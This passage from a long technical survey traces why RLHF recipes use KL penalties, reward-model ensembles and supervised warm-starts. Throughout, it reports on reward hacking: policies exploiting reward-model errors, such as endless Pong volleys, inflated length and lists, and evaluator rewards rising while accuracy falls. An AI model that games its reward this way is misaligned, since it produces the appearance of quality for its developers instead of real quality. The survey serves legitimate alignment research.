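| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

Finally, if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference model can raise the average V only slightly. So some policies have an enormous reward, a negligible penalty and almost no improvement in V, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

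The penalty does work if V and X are both light-tailed, X is independent of V, and V has no upper limit. The true value of the optimal policy then grows without bound as β shrinks towards zero, which means the guarantee comes from weakening the penalty.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their example, the errors are light-tailed and average zero for every response, but only mediocre responses have any error. Selecting for ever higher rewards then picks mediocre responses that happened to get a large error, so the true value stays low.

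To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text that the larger model would badly overrate. The highest-scoring text they found had a score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The reference model was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

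This is hard to reconcile with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, because light-tailed, independent errors should not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent, so that the features a policy exploits also make its responses worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

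A bounded reward has no heavy tail. A program that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one can still misgrade an answer, but the error is never larger than 1.

### Dropping the penalty in reasoning models

By 2025 many teams were using rewards of this kind to train models to reason, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It keeps a KL penalty but adds it to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

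*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced a modified version of GRPO without the KL penalty. The paper argues that training on human feedback aims to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning can move a long way, so "this restriction is not necessary". It does not cite the absence of a reward model to over-exploit, which would have been a natural reason for removing the penalty. It mentions reward hacking only in the next section, as a reason for using a rule to check answers.

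A policy's moving far without a restriction is equally good evidence for removing the restriction and for keeping it. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the policy loses anything valuable as it moves, which the experiments didn't measure. The researchers started from ordinary GRPO, which scored 30 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and reached 50 by adding five changes one at a time. Removing the penalty was not one of the five, so the effect of removing it is unknown.

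Other teams adopted DAPO's removal of the KL penalty along with the rest of its method. *UloRL* (2025) removes the penalty "Following DAPO" and gives no argument at that point. *BFS-PO* (Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for shortening chains of reasoning, uses the whole DAPO objective, which has no KL term.

Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, removed the penalty for a different reason. They were training a 20-billion-parameter model to answer entrance-exam questions at PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company, and the policy and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of their two H100 processors. They trained only a small set of added parameters, 0.15% of the total, and kept the original weights frozen. In principle, they could have recovered the reference model without a second copy by switching the additions off, though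 not every set-up makes this convenient. They did not claim that the penalty was useless, and the memory limit would have applied even if the penalty had been valuable.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the penalty still serves a purpose when a program checks the answers. With a right-or-wrong reward, every policy that always answers correctly gets full marks, so the reward alone doesn't determine which of them training should produce. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the penalty does determine this. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, in their original proportions. A model that used two valid methods equally often would keep using both. With any positive β, the optimal policy still gives some wrong answers, but they can be very rare. If the reference model is right 20% of the time, the optimal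 policy at β = 0.1 is wrong about 0.02% of the time.

The other paper, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), deals with checkers that accept some wrong answers. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards exploiting these errors, but it limits movement towards correct solutions just as much. It guarantees a low rate of exploitation only if the reference model rarely exploits the checker and the policy stays close to that model. Jaques and colleagues had the same problem with their carbon chains.

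### Exploration

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty encourages the policy to explore, but Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) weakened it in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* to allow more exploration.

They taught a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight digits. Most of the steps carried over. The model tended to fail at a few points, which the researchers call critical tokens, where it had to handle the extra digit and was tempted to treat the number as shorter than it was. At these points the original model was also unusually uncertain. The researchers therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by a power of

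certainty = 1 − (entropy of the reference model's prediction) / (largest possible entropy)

The penalty is at full strength where the reference model gives one option all the probability, and falls to zero where it gives every option equal probability. The model trained this way did much better than one trained with the ordinary penalty.

Despite their paper's title, Vassoyan and colleagues kept the penalty for the parts of the task that the model could already do. The probabilities at the critical tokens also suggest that finding the right choice was only part of the difficulty. With the ordinary penalty, the model's probability of making the right choice often rose and then fell back to roughly where it had begun, because the penalty kept pulling it towards the reference model's uncertain predictions.

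This partly reconciles the two claims. The penalty preserves the reference model's spread of options. That helps a policy that would otherwise commit too early to one response, but hinders one that needs to become confident where the reference model was unsure, or to try something the reference model would rarely write. Stiennon and colleagues were training a model to summarize, which it could already do fairly well, so committing too early was probably the greater danger. The arithmetic experiment was designed around the danger of the penalty holding the policy back, and it covers only one tiny model and one task.

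*DAPO* also addresses exploration, but through the upper limit on each update rather than the KL penalty. In the first runs with PPO and GRPO, the responses to a question quickly became almost identical, which the paper attributes to this limit. With the usual setting of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Raising the limit to 28% kept the responses more varied, which had been one of the KL penalty's purposes in 2019.

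### Forgetting

More recent papers often give the penalty another purpose, which is to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists forgetting among the problems the penalty is meant to mitigate, along with drift in the model's language and overoptimization. OpenAI did not give forgetting as a reason for the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues used next-word training to counter it. But Jaques and colleagues, whose work predates all of the OpenAI papers, used the penalty mainly to prevent forgetting.

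Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, tested the KL penalty directly on a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They trained the model with GRPO, once with the penalty and once without, and tracked its scores on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher for most of the run, but its score later began to fall while the penalized model's kept rising. On general benchmarks, the penalized model did better throughout and its results fluctuated less.

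Hong and colleagues concluded that the penalty should vary with the difficulty of the question. Their method reduces the penalty for correct answers to questions that the model usually gets wrong. If seven of eight attempts fail, the penalty on the successful one drops to about 29% of its normal strength. The model's score rose from 57.8 to 66.2 on MathVista, a reasoning benchmark, and from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar, a general one. A second change, which discouraged long wrong answers, may have contributed to these gains.

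Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied what predicts forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. In each case they compared SFT with reinforcement learning and then tested unrelated skills. At the same level of success on the new task, SFT had damaged the old skills much more than reinforcement learning had.

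The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task alone, predicted forgetting best. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones and tested what it remembered about pictures of clothing. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while the size of the change in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%, and the researchers attributed the lower figure to noisier measurements.

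Shenfeld and colleagues did not use a KL penalty, yet their reinforcement learning runs stayed close to the original model. They attribute this to training on the model's own responses, which can only shift probability among things the model already writes, whereas SFT can pull the model towards examples it would never have produced. They also proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting point, even without a penalty. So distance from the original model does seem to matter for forgetting, but the penalty may not be what keeps that distance small.

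*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested that possibility by running GRPO with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The experiments covered three tasks and used Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The choice between GRPO and SFT made a far larger difference. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama learned an arithmetic game, SFT raised its score on the game by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised the game score by 60.4 points without lowering the average on other tasks. SFT also caused little forgetting when the researchers generated new examples from the current model at the start of every pass. They report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always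 hold in their experiments.

The two direct tests of the penalty therefore disagree. One possible reason is the length of training. Chen and colleagues trained for only two passes over the data, and in Hong and colleagues' experiment the unpenalized model led on MathVista at first and declined only later in the run. But Hong and colleagues also worked with images, where abilities may be more fragile, and their penalized model did better on general benchmarks from early on. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

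There is also some doubt about what either test switched on and off. Training programs can't compute the exact KL divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from the responses they sample. Shah and colleagues showed that an estimate can be right on average and still push the model in the wrong direction. When one common formula is placed in the loss, its gradient averages out to zero, so the reported penalty only adds noise to training. GRPO uses another formula, whose gradient doesn't match the gradient of the penalized objective either. A short calculation shows that GRPO weights its correction at each token by π₀/π, the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This turns an average over the policy's choices into an average over the reference model's, which gives the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence taken in the opposite direction.

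The reversed divergence penalizes a policy for no longer saying things the reference model would say, which is close to what is needed to prevent forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that this direction predicted forgetting best, though only slightly better than the usual one (96% against 93%). GRPO's penalty may thus suit its newer purpose partly by accident. However, when Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, a correct implementation of the original penalty gave better results both in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. They also found that a penalty can stabilize training when the responses come from an out-of-date copy of the policy, a problem earlier researchers had handled by limiting the distance from the previous policy.

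### What was at stake

Some recipes from 2026 still include the penalty. *APEX-Searcher* (2026), a system that plans and runs searches, uses a small coefficient of 0.01 "to regularize the policy updates and prevent divergence from the reference model". This describes what a KL penalty does but doesn't explain why divergence would be bad.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) is more specific about the purpose of its penalty, which it describes under the heading "Retaining the initial model's behavior". The penalty therefore applies only to tokens for which the reward gives no signal, so it never interferes with what the model learns from the reward. A penalty meant to stop the model from exploiting its reward would have to apply to the tokens for which the reward does give a signal. Each round of training also has the model imitate its original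 answers to about 2,500 general prompts.

Researchers who dropped the KL penalty in 2025 gave up several possible benefits, but their stated reason addressed only the idea that a policy should stay near its starting point. This may well have been harmless for the *DAPO* team, who wanted a model that could solve competition mathematics and trained one. But a mathematics score would not have shown whether the model had become worse at other tasks or now solved each problem in only one way. Those losses matter more to someone who copies the objective to train a general assistant. To check for them, the team would have needed one more training run, with the penalty left in, and a set of tests from outside mathematics.

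## Reward model ensembles: from choosing questions to resisting reward hacking

The KL penalty discourages good and bad departures from the reference model alike. If developers knew which reward scores to distrust, they could discourage only the responses that depend on those scores. To guess which scores those are, they can train an ensemble of several reward models. Where the models' scores for a response differ widely, at least some of the scores must be wrong. Since 2023, most papers on ensembles have presented them as a defence against reward hacking. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), which first scaled up learning from human comparisons, used an ensemble mainly to choose which comparisons to ask people about.

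### Three predictors and a shortage of human time

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without using the tasks' own scores. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better clip. A reward model, which the researchers called a reward predictor, learned from these choices and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. One aim was to use little human feedback, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

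The researchers trained three predictors instead of one, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. Each sample was as large as the full set but drawn with replacement, so it repeated some comparisons and missed about 37% of them. As a result, the three predictors differed somewhat.

The researchers gathered ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed. Each of the three predictors estimated the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the researchers showed people the pairs whose estimates had the highest variance. A person's answer will correct at least one predictor if the estimates are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but it will probably add little if all three are 0.9.

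The researchers computed the reward by putting the three predictors on a common scale and averaging them. They were less specific about why they averaged. They listed the ensemble among several modifications that had helped in early experiments, and elsewhere among the changes that let them handle complex reward models and modern reinforcement learning.

They then removed components one at a time. In one set of runs they kept the three predictors but chose clips at random. In another they trained a single predictor, which also meant choosing clips at random because there was no disagreement to measure. They concluded that choosing by disagreement was "a crude approximation" and that in some tasks it made performance worse. They wrote that ideally one would choose the question whose answer is expected to be most valuable, and left that to future work. They didn't separately discuss the effect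 of averaging the predictors.

### How the 2017 system avoided exploitation

A different ablation did produce something that people would now call reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They reasoned that the system encounters new situations as its behaviour changes, so a predictor trained only on early clips captures only part of the true reward.

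"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says that collecting comparisons during training prevents the system from "exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function", and that human feedback generally needs to be intertwined with reinforcement learning. In the Atari experiments, the predictors were trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons to give new ones enough weight.

The ensemble did not prevent the endless volleys. The researchers describe this ablation as changing only the timing of human feedback, so the system was presumably exploiting the average of three predictors. This is limited evidence against ensembles as a defence, because the predictors were small and nothing penalized disagreement between them. Still, the paper offers some evidence against using ensembles to resist reward hacking, the purpose later authors gave them, and no evidence in favour.

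### Choosing questions for language models

Later work on language models by Ziegler and colleagues and by Stiennon and colleagues each used a single reward model instead of an ensemble, as Gleave and Irving (2022) pointed out in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Gleave and Irving judged from the 2017 results that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement had reduced the feedback needed in around three quarters of the tasks, and they hoped for a similar reduction with text. Stiennon and colleagues used roughly 100,000 comparisons, which at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work.

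They also suggested that reinforcement learning could avoid responses with uncertain scores. This might replace the KL penalty in tasks where staying near the pretrained model limits the policy's performance. They did not test the idea, but it is an early statement of what soon became the main purpose of reward model ensembles.

To test ensembles for choosing questions, their original purpose, Gleave and Irving used reward models with 417 million parameters. Each model started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, and was trained on a random half of the comparisons, with double weight. The experiment used about 93,000 existing comparisons of summaries, with the human answers hidden. The researchers could reveal 4,096 answers, choosing each comparison from 16 drawn at random. They tried choosing the comparison with the most disagreement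 between ensemble members, the one that a randomly selected member scored highest, and the one about which a single model was least confident. None of these methods did significantly better than choosing at random.

A reward model can be uncertain because it lacks data or because people are divided. If half of all readers prefer each summary, the correct prediction is 50%, and another label won't make the model more certain. Disagreement between ensemble members should separate the two cases, since members trained on enough data would all predict 50%.

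To test whether the ensemble's disagreement tracked its error, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human data and used it in place of people, so they knew the true probability behind every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so its overall confidence was about right, but its disagreement was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

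Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues had used small networks trained from scratch, which have more freedom to differ. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the labelled data needed, but only if the members stay close to that model, which leaves them little room to vary. Gleave and Irving also noted that they chose only among existing pairs of summaries, and that pairs written specially to be informative might have shown a benefit.

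This result gave researchers a good reason to stop using ensembles to choose questions. It was also a reason to be cautious about the proposal to use them against reward hacking, because avoiding uncertain scores makes a policy safer only if the uncertainty is related to the reward model's errors.

### A defence against overoptimization

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, described their work as the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in language models trained on human feedback. They credited the idea to other areas of machine learning, where combining several estimates often makes a system more robust. They compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k that k reward models give to a response:

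mean: R = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst case: R = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance of R₁, …, R_k

Here λ sets how much disagreement among the reward models lowers the result. The second and third rules are conservative, meaning that one unusually high score can't raise the result much. As an example, five reward models score three responses to the same prompt, with λ = 0.5.

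| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decent answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A bad answer that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A bad answer that all five overrate | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the second response above the first, but both conservative rules reverse that order. All three rules rank the third response highest.

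The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a "gold" reward model to score the policy's outputs. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million. Real annotators often disagree, so in one version Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

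In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the two conservative rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model on the noisy data, Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy ended up considerably worse. This is the best evidence that ensembles serve the newer purpose, although the ensemble still needed a small KL penalty.

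Gleave and Irving had attributed their negative result to ensemble members being too similar. The members of these ensembles were at least as similar, yet the ensembles helped. The two findings are compatible because the two uses have different requirements. Disagreement is only worth using to choose questions if it works better than random choice, which takes no extra computation and is hard to improve on. An ensemble used as a reward only has to be harder to exploit than one of its members, and slight differences between the members' errors can be enough for that.

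### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, directly tested whether a shared pretrained model limits an ensemble. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and which text it samples. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models of each size for each task. They combined these into "pretrain ensembles", whose members came from different pretraining runs, and "finetune ensembles", whose members came from the same pretraining run.

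On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they diverged on the responses that optimization favoured. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best responses from 16 candidates more than half the time. The models' rankings of the policy's outputs also became less alike as reinforcement learning proceeded, especially with a weak KL penalty.

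Pretrain ensembles did better than finetune ensembles. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used the largest reward models to select the best of many candidates, then used an even larger one to compare each selected summary with an ordinary output of the SFT model. Summaries selected by pretrain ensembles won 90% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for finetune ensembles and 85.3% for single models. This advantage is modest, considering that it requires pretraining five language models. Under reinforcement learning, true quality fell most often with single models and least often with pretrain ensembles.

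The method of combining scores mattered less than Coste and colleagues' results suggest. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and taking the lowest score generally did worse than the alternatives. Only the gaps between scores matter, so one reward model's scores for a prompt could all be 3 points lower than another's without either model being wrong. Taking the lowest score would then always use the lower-scoring model and ignore the other. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

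The policies' outputs also showed five patterns that ensembles did not prevent. An assistant trained to be helpful used lists in roughly half of its outputs, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because fewer specific claims mean fewer chances to be wrong. In every case the individual reward models pushed the policy in the same direction, so their average did too. These are real examples of the case in the third row of the table.

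To explain why the ensemble's disagreement gave no warning, the paper cites earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries in this dataset. Every reward model can learn from this that length is good, and will then extrapolate to summaries much longer than any it saw in training. The policy starts to produce these very long summaries, and the reward models all give them high, nearly equal scores.

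The evaluator can miss the same errors as the ensembles. The larger reward model used to evaluate these experiments was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced it with a general-purpose language model not trained on those data, they found more reward hacking. They described their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues, whose experiments used a gold model and randomly reversed labels, which could not reproduce every bias that real annotators share.

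### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble also takes more computation than a single model, because every member has to score every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights (the numbers inside the networks) to make a single model. In a summarization experiment, an AI judge preferred the policy trained with this model to one trained with an ordinary reward model 79.4% of the time.

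Weight averaging works only if the models share their pretraining, since otherwise the average of two good networks is usually a bad one. It therefore can't combine models with different pretraining, the kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. Ramé and colleagues argue that, in compensation, it does more than an ordinary ensemble to suppress patterns that only some training runs learn. In a simplified mathematical model, a pattern that each run learns with probability p has a strength proportional to p in an ensemble and to p² in a weight average. A quirk that appears in one run out of five thus falls to 0.2 of its full strength in an ensemble and to 0.04 in a weight average. A pattern that every run learns keeps its full strength under both methods, whether it is a genuine sign of quality or a flaw such as a preference for long answers.

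The introduction to *WARM* credits two recent papers with showing that ensembles mitigate reward hacking, and says only that Christiano and colleagues (2017) had used an ensemble. A few pages later, *WARM* lists the 2017 paper among the works that showed the mitigation. Anyone who relied on that sentence would mistakenly conclude that resisting reward hacking had been the purpose, or at least a finding, from the beginning.

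### What averaging and disagreement can do

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out mathematically which errors an ensemble removes and which ones its disagreement reveals. In a simple version of their analysis, the score that reward model j gives to a response has three parts:

score of model j = q + c + u_j

The true quality of the response is q, c is an error that all the models make, and u_j is an error peculiar to model j. Suppose that the errors are independent of one another and average zero, and that every u_j has the same variance, Var(u). With J models,

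variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

where disagreement means the variance of the models' scores around their own average. Adding models shrinks the individual errors but leaves the shared error as it was. The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula at all, so disagreement says nothing about its size.

If five reward models all score a response 6, its true quality may be 6, or it may be −1 with a shared error of 7. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, shared errors cannot be identified from the models' scores without outside evidence or further assumptions.

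They summarise the value of an ensemble as an effective number of independent models, using a formula from survey statistics:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. For five models with a correlation of 0.6,

J_eff = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5

Averaging five such models reduces error about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones. Ten models would be equivalent to only 1.56 independent ones, and no number of models could exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If each model's error has a variance of 1, the average of the five has an error variance of 0.68, of which 0.6 comes from error the models share. The expected disagreement among the five is 0.32, equal to the variance that averaging removes.

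The two purposes therefore require different things of an ensemble. For choosing questions, disagreement should be high where a new label would correct the models. This can work even when the ensemble's average is already fairly reliable, because the label still shows which members were wrong. For resisting reward hacking, the average itself needs to be accurate on the responses the policy learns to produce, and the members can agree closely on those responses while sharing a large error. A penalty on disagreement, like the one in the uncertainty-weighted rule, mostly targets errors that averaging has already reduced, which may be why it improves little on using the mean alone in some experiments.

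Optimization makes the remaining error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that when best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of K responses, the ensemble's mean score overstates that response's quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, where v is the error variance of the mean score. This assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. With 32 responses and the variances above, the limit is 2.6 for one model, 2.2 for the five correlated models and 1.2 for five independent ones.

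They also tested five existing reward models on mathematics problems, scoring up to 32 attempts at each problem. The ensemble of five chose correct answers more often than a single model did, by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), and overstated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate methods of combining scores led to significantly better choices than taking the mean. However, the small model that wrote the attempts solved only 3% of the problems, so differences between the methods would have been hard to detect. In a separate test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

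Fresh human comparisons of a system's current behavior, the safeguard at issue in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment, provide this outside evidence. They can expose an error that all the reward models share as easily as one that only a single model makes, so they were suited to a problem that the ensemble could not have solved. But human labels have shared errors too, and a preference for long summaries may come back with every new batch.

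### Ensembles and panels in 2026

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calls ensembling a "widely used practice" and offers a proof that it mitigates reward hacking. The proof concerns the best possible policy for the average of n reward models under a KL penalty. As n grows, this policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the perfect reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models.

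The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws whose scores would average out to the true reward, so c is zero in the notation above. The researchers describe their assumptions as mild and acknowledge leaving systematic bias to future work, but Eisenstein and colleagues had found systematic bias in real ensembles. If every model overrates lists, averaging more of them still gives a reward that overrates lists. The theorem explains why ensembles help with random differences between training runs, which is a narrower purpose than resisting reward hacking in general.

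Shared pretraining does not seem to be the whole problem, because reward hacking can also occur when the evaluators come from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on grade-school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model in training and three fixed models from other developers evaluated each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". This average was smoother than the reward from a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward continued to rise. The paper concludes that using several evaluators is "not sufficient" to prevent reward hacking.

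Panels of AI judges, which developers use to evaluate finished models, rest on similar reasoning. The usual justification is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each juror is right more often than not and they vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

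The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. The same formula as before gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Panels can still be useful, because it took 100 human labels per item to find out which judge was best, and someone without those labels might have chosen a worse one. But Kohli's results undermine the practice of treating a unanimous answer as nearly certain, since the answer was wrong about 9% of the time when all nine judges agreed.

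Papers on new methods still give resisting reward hacking as the purpose of an ensemble. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train a reward model with eight internal components and merge them into an ordinary network, hoping to keep the benefits of an ensemble without the extra computation. They acknowledge that ensembles remain vulnerable when their members have similar biases. In most of their comparisons, the merged model led to better policies than ensembles or weight averaging.

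Fu and Xue's comparison with a single reward model is less informative than it looks. They set the KL penalty weight to 0.01, citing Coste and colleagues. In that earlier work, 0.01 was enough for a conservative ensemble, but a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed 0.2. In Fu and Xue's experiments, the single reward model showed the familiar collapse in true quality at 0.01. Their models and data were different, so 0.2 might not have been the right value, but a fair comparison would have used a weight chosen for the single model.

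Some researchers still use reward model ensembles for their original purpose of choosing questions. In a small pilot study, Afrin and Shihab used disagreement between reward models to choose the comparisons for DPO training. With only three training runs, they could not tell whether this helped.

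## Supervised warm-starts: baseline, starting point, format lesson and source of first successes

Most developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning first train it to imitate example responses. Their stated reasons for this warm-start have changed several times. In 2018, researchers added demonstrations to reinforcement learning because a system that starts from random behaviour may never do anything worth rewarding. The first papers on language models treated the supervised model as a baseline and a convenient starting point, and later ones described supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as teaching the model a format. Since 2025, several papers have returned to a reason close to the one from 2018.

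### Demonstrations for Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the system that Christiano and colleagues had built a year earlier. That system began by acting more or less at random. In a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get past several hazards before scoring, random play makes almost no progress. People then have to choose between clips of equally aimless movement, so their choices convey little information. Ibarz and colleagues also considered comparisons inefficient, because they yield only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour.

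The remedy was to have an expert play each game first. The system learned to imitate the expert, people compared clips of the system's play, and it was then trained further with reinforcement learning. The demonstrations stayed in the training data throughout, so they had a larger role than demonstrations do in a warm-start today.

The researchers tested nine games, mostly with a program standing in for the human judges. Without demonstrations, the system made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q*bert, demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement. In most of the games where exploration is easier, demonstrations made little difference, but they worsened results in the racing game Enduro, which the expert had played relatively poorly. Enduro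 was also the only game in which every version of the system surpassed human performance.

### From experimental comparison to standard stage

The 2018 reason for demonstrations was weaker for GPT-2 because pretrained language models don't start from random behaviour, and GPT-2 could already follow an article with something like a summary. Ziegler and colleagues were also interested in tasks for which few good examples exist. For their style tasks, they used SFT on books before reinforcement learning, presumably because the prompts were passages from books. For summarization, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model and ran a warm-started version for comparison.

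Their labellers clearly preferred the version without it, but the two versions also differed in how much they copied.

| Measure | Reddit posts, no warm-start | Reddit posts, warm-start | News, no warm-start | News, warm-start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers' preference | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| Whole sentences copied from the source | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 11 | 29 | 20 |
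| Overlap with human-written summaries (average ROUGE score) | 11.2 | 12.5 | 28.7 | 31.6 |

The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true and quick to check. The same labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to a human-written summary 89% of the time. They may therefore have preferred the model without a warm-start largely because it copied.

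The preference was understandable, because the warm-started model paraphrased badly and often swapped names. But the comparison can't show whether a warm-start helps a model that has to summarize in its own words. ROUGE scores were higher for the warm-started model, but they measure resemblance to human-written summaries, and only that model had trained on such summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues removed much of the incentive to copy. They trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the opening sentences works so well for news, and they supervised their labellers more closely. In describing their models, they list three uses for the supervised model: writing the first summaries for people to compare, initializing the reward model and the reinforcement learning policy, and serving as a baseline. The list doesn't explain why reinforcement learning should start from the supervised model.

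The paper used the supervised model as a baseline to support its main claim. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

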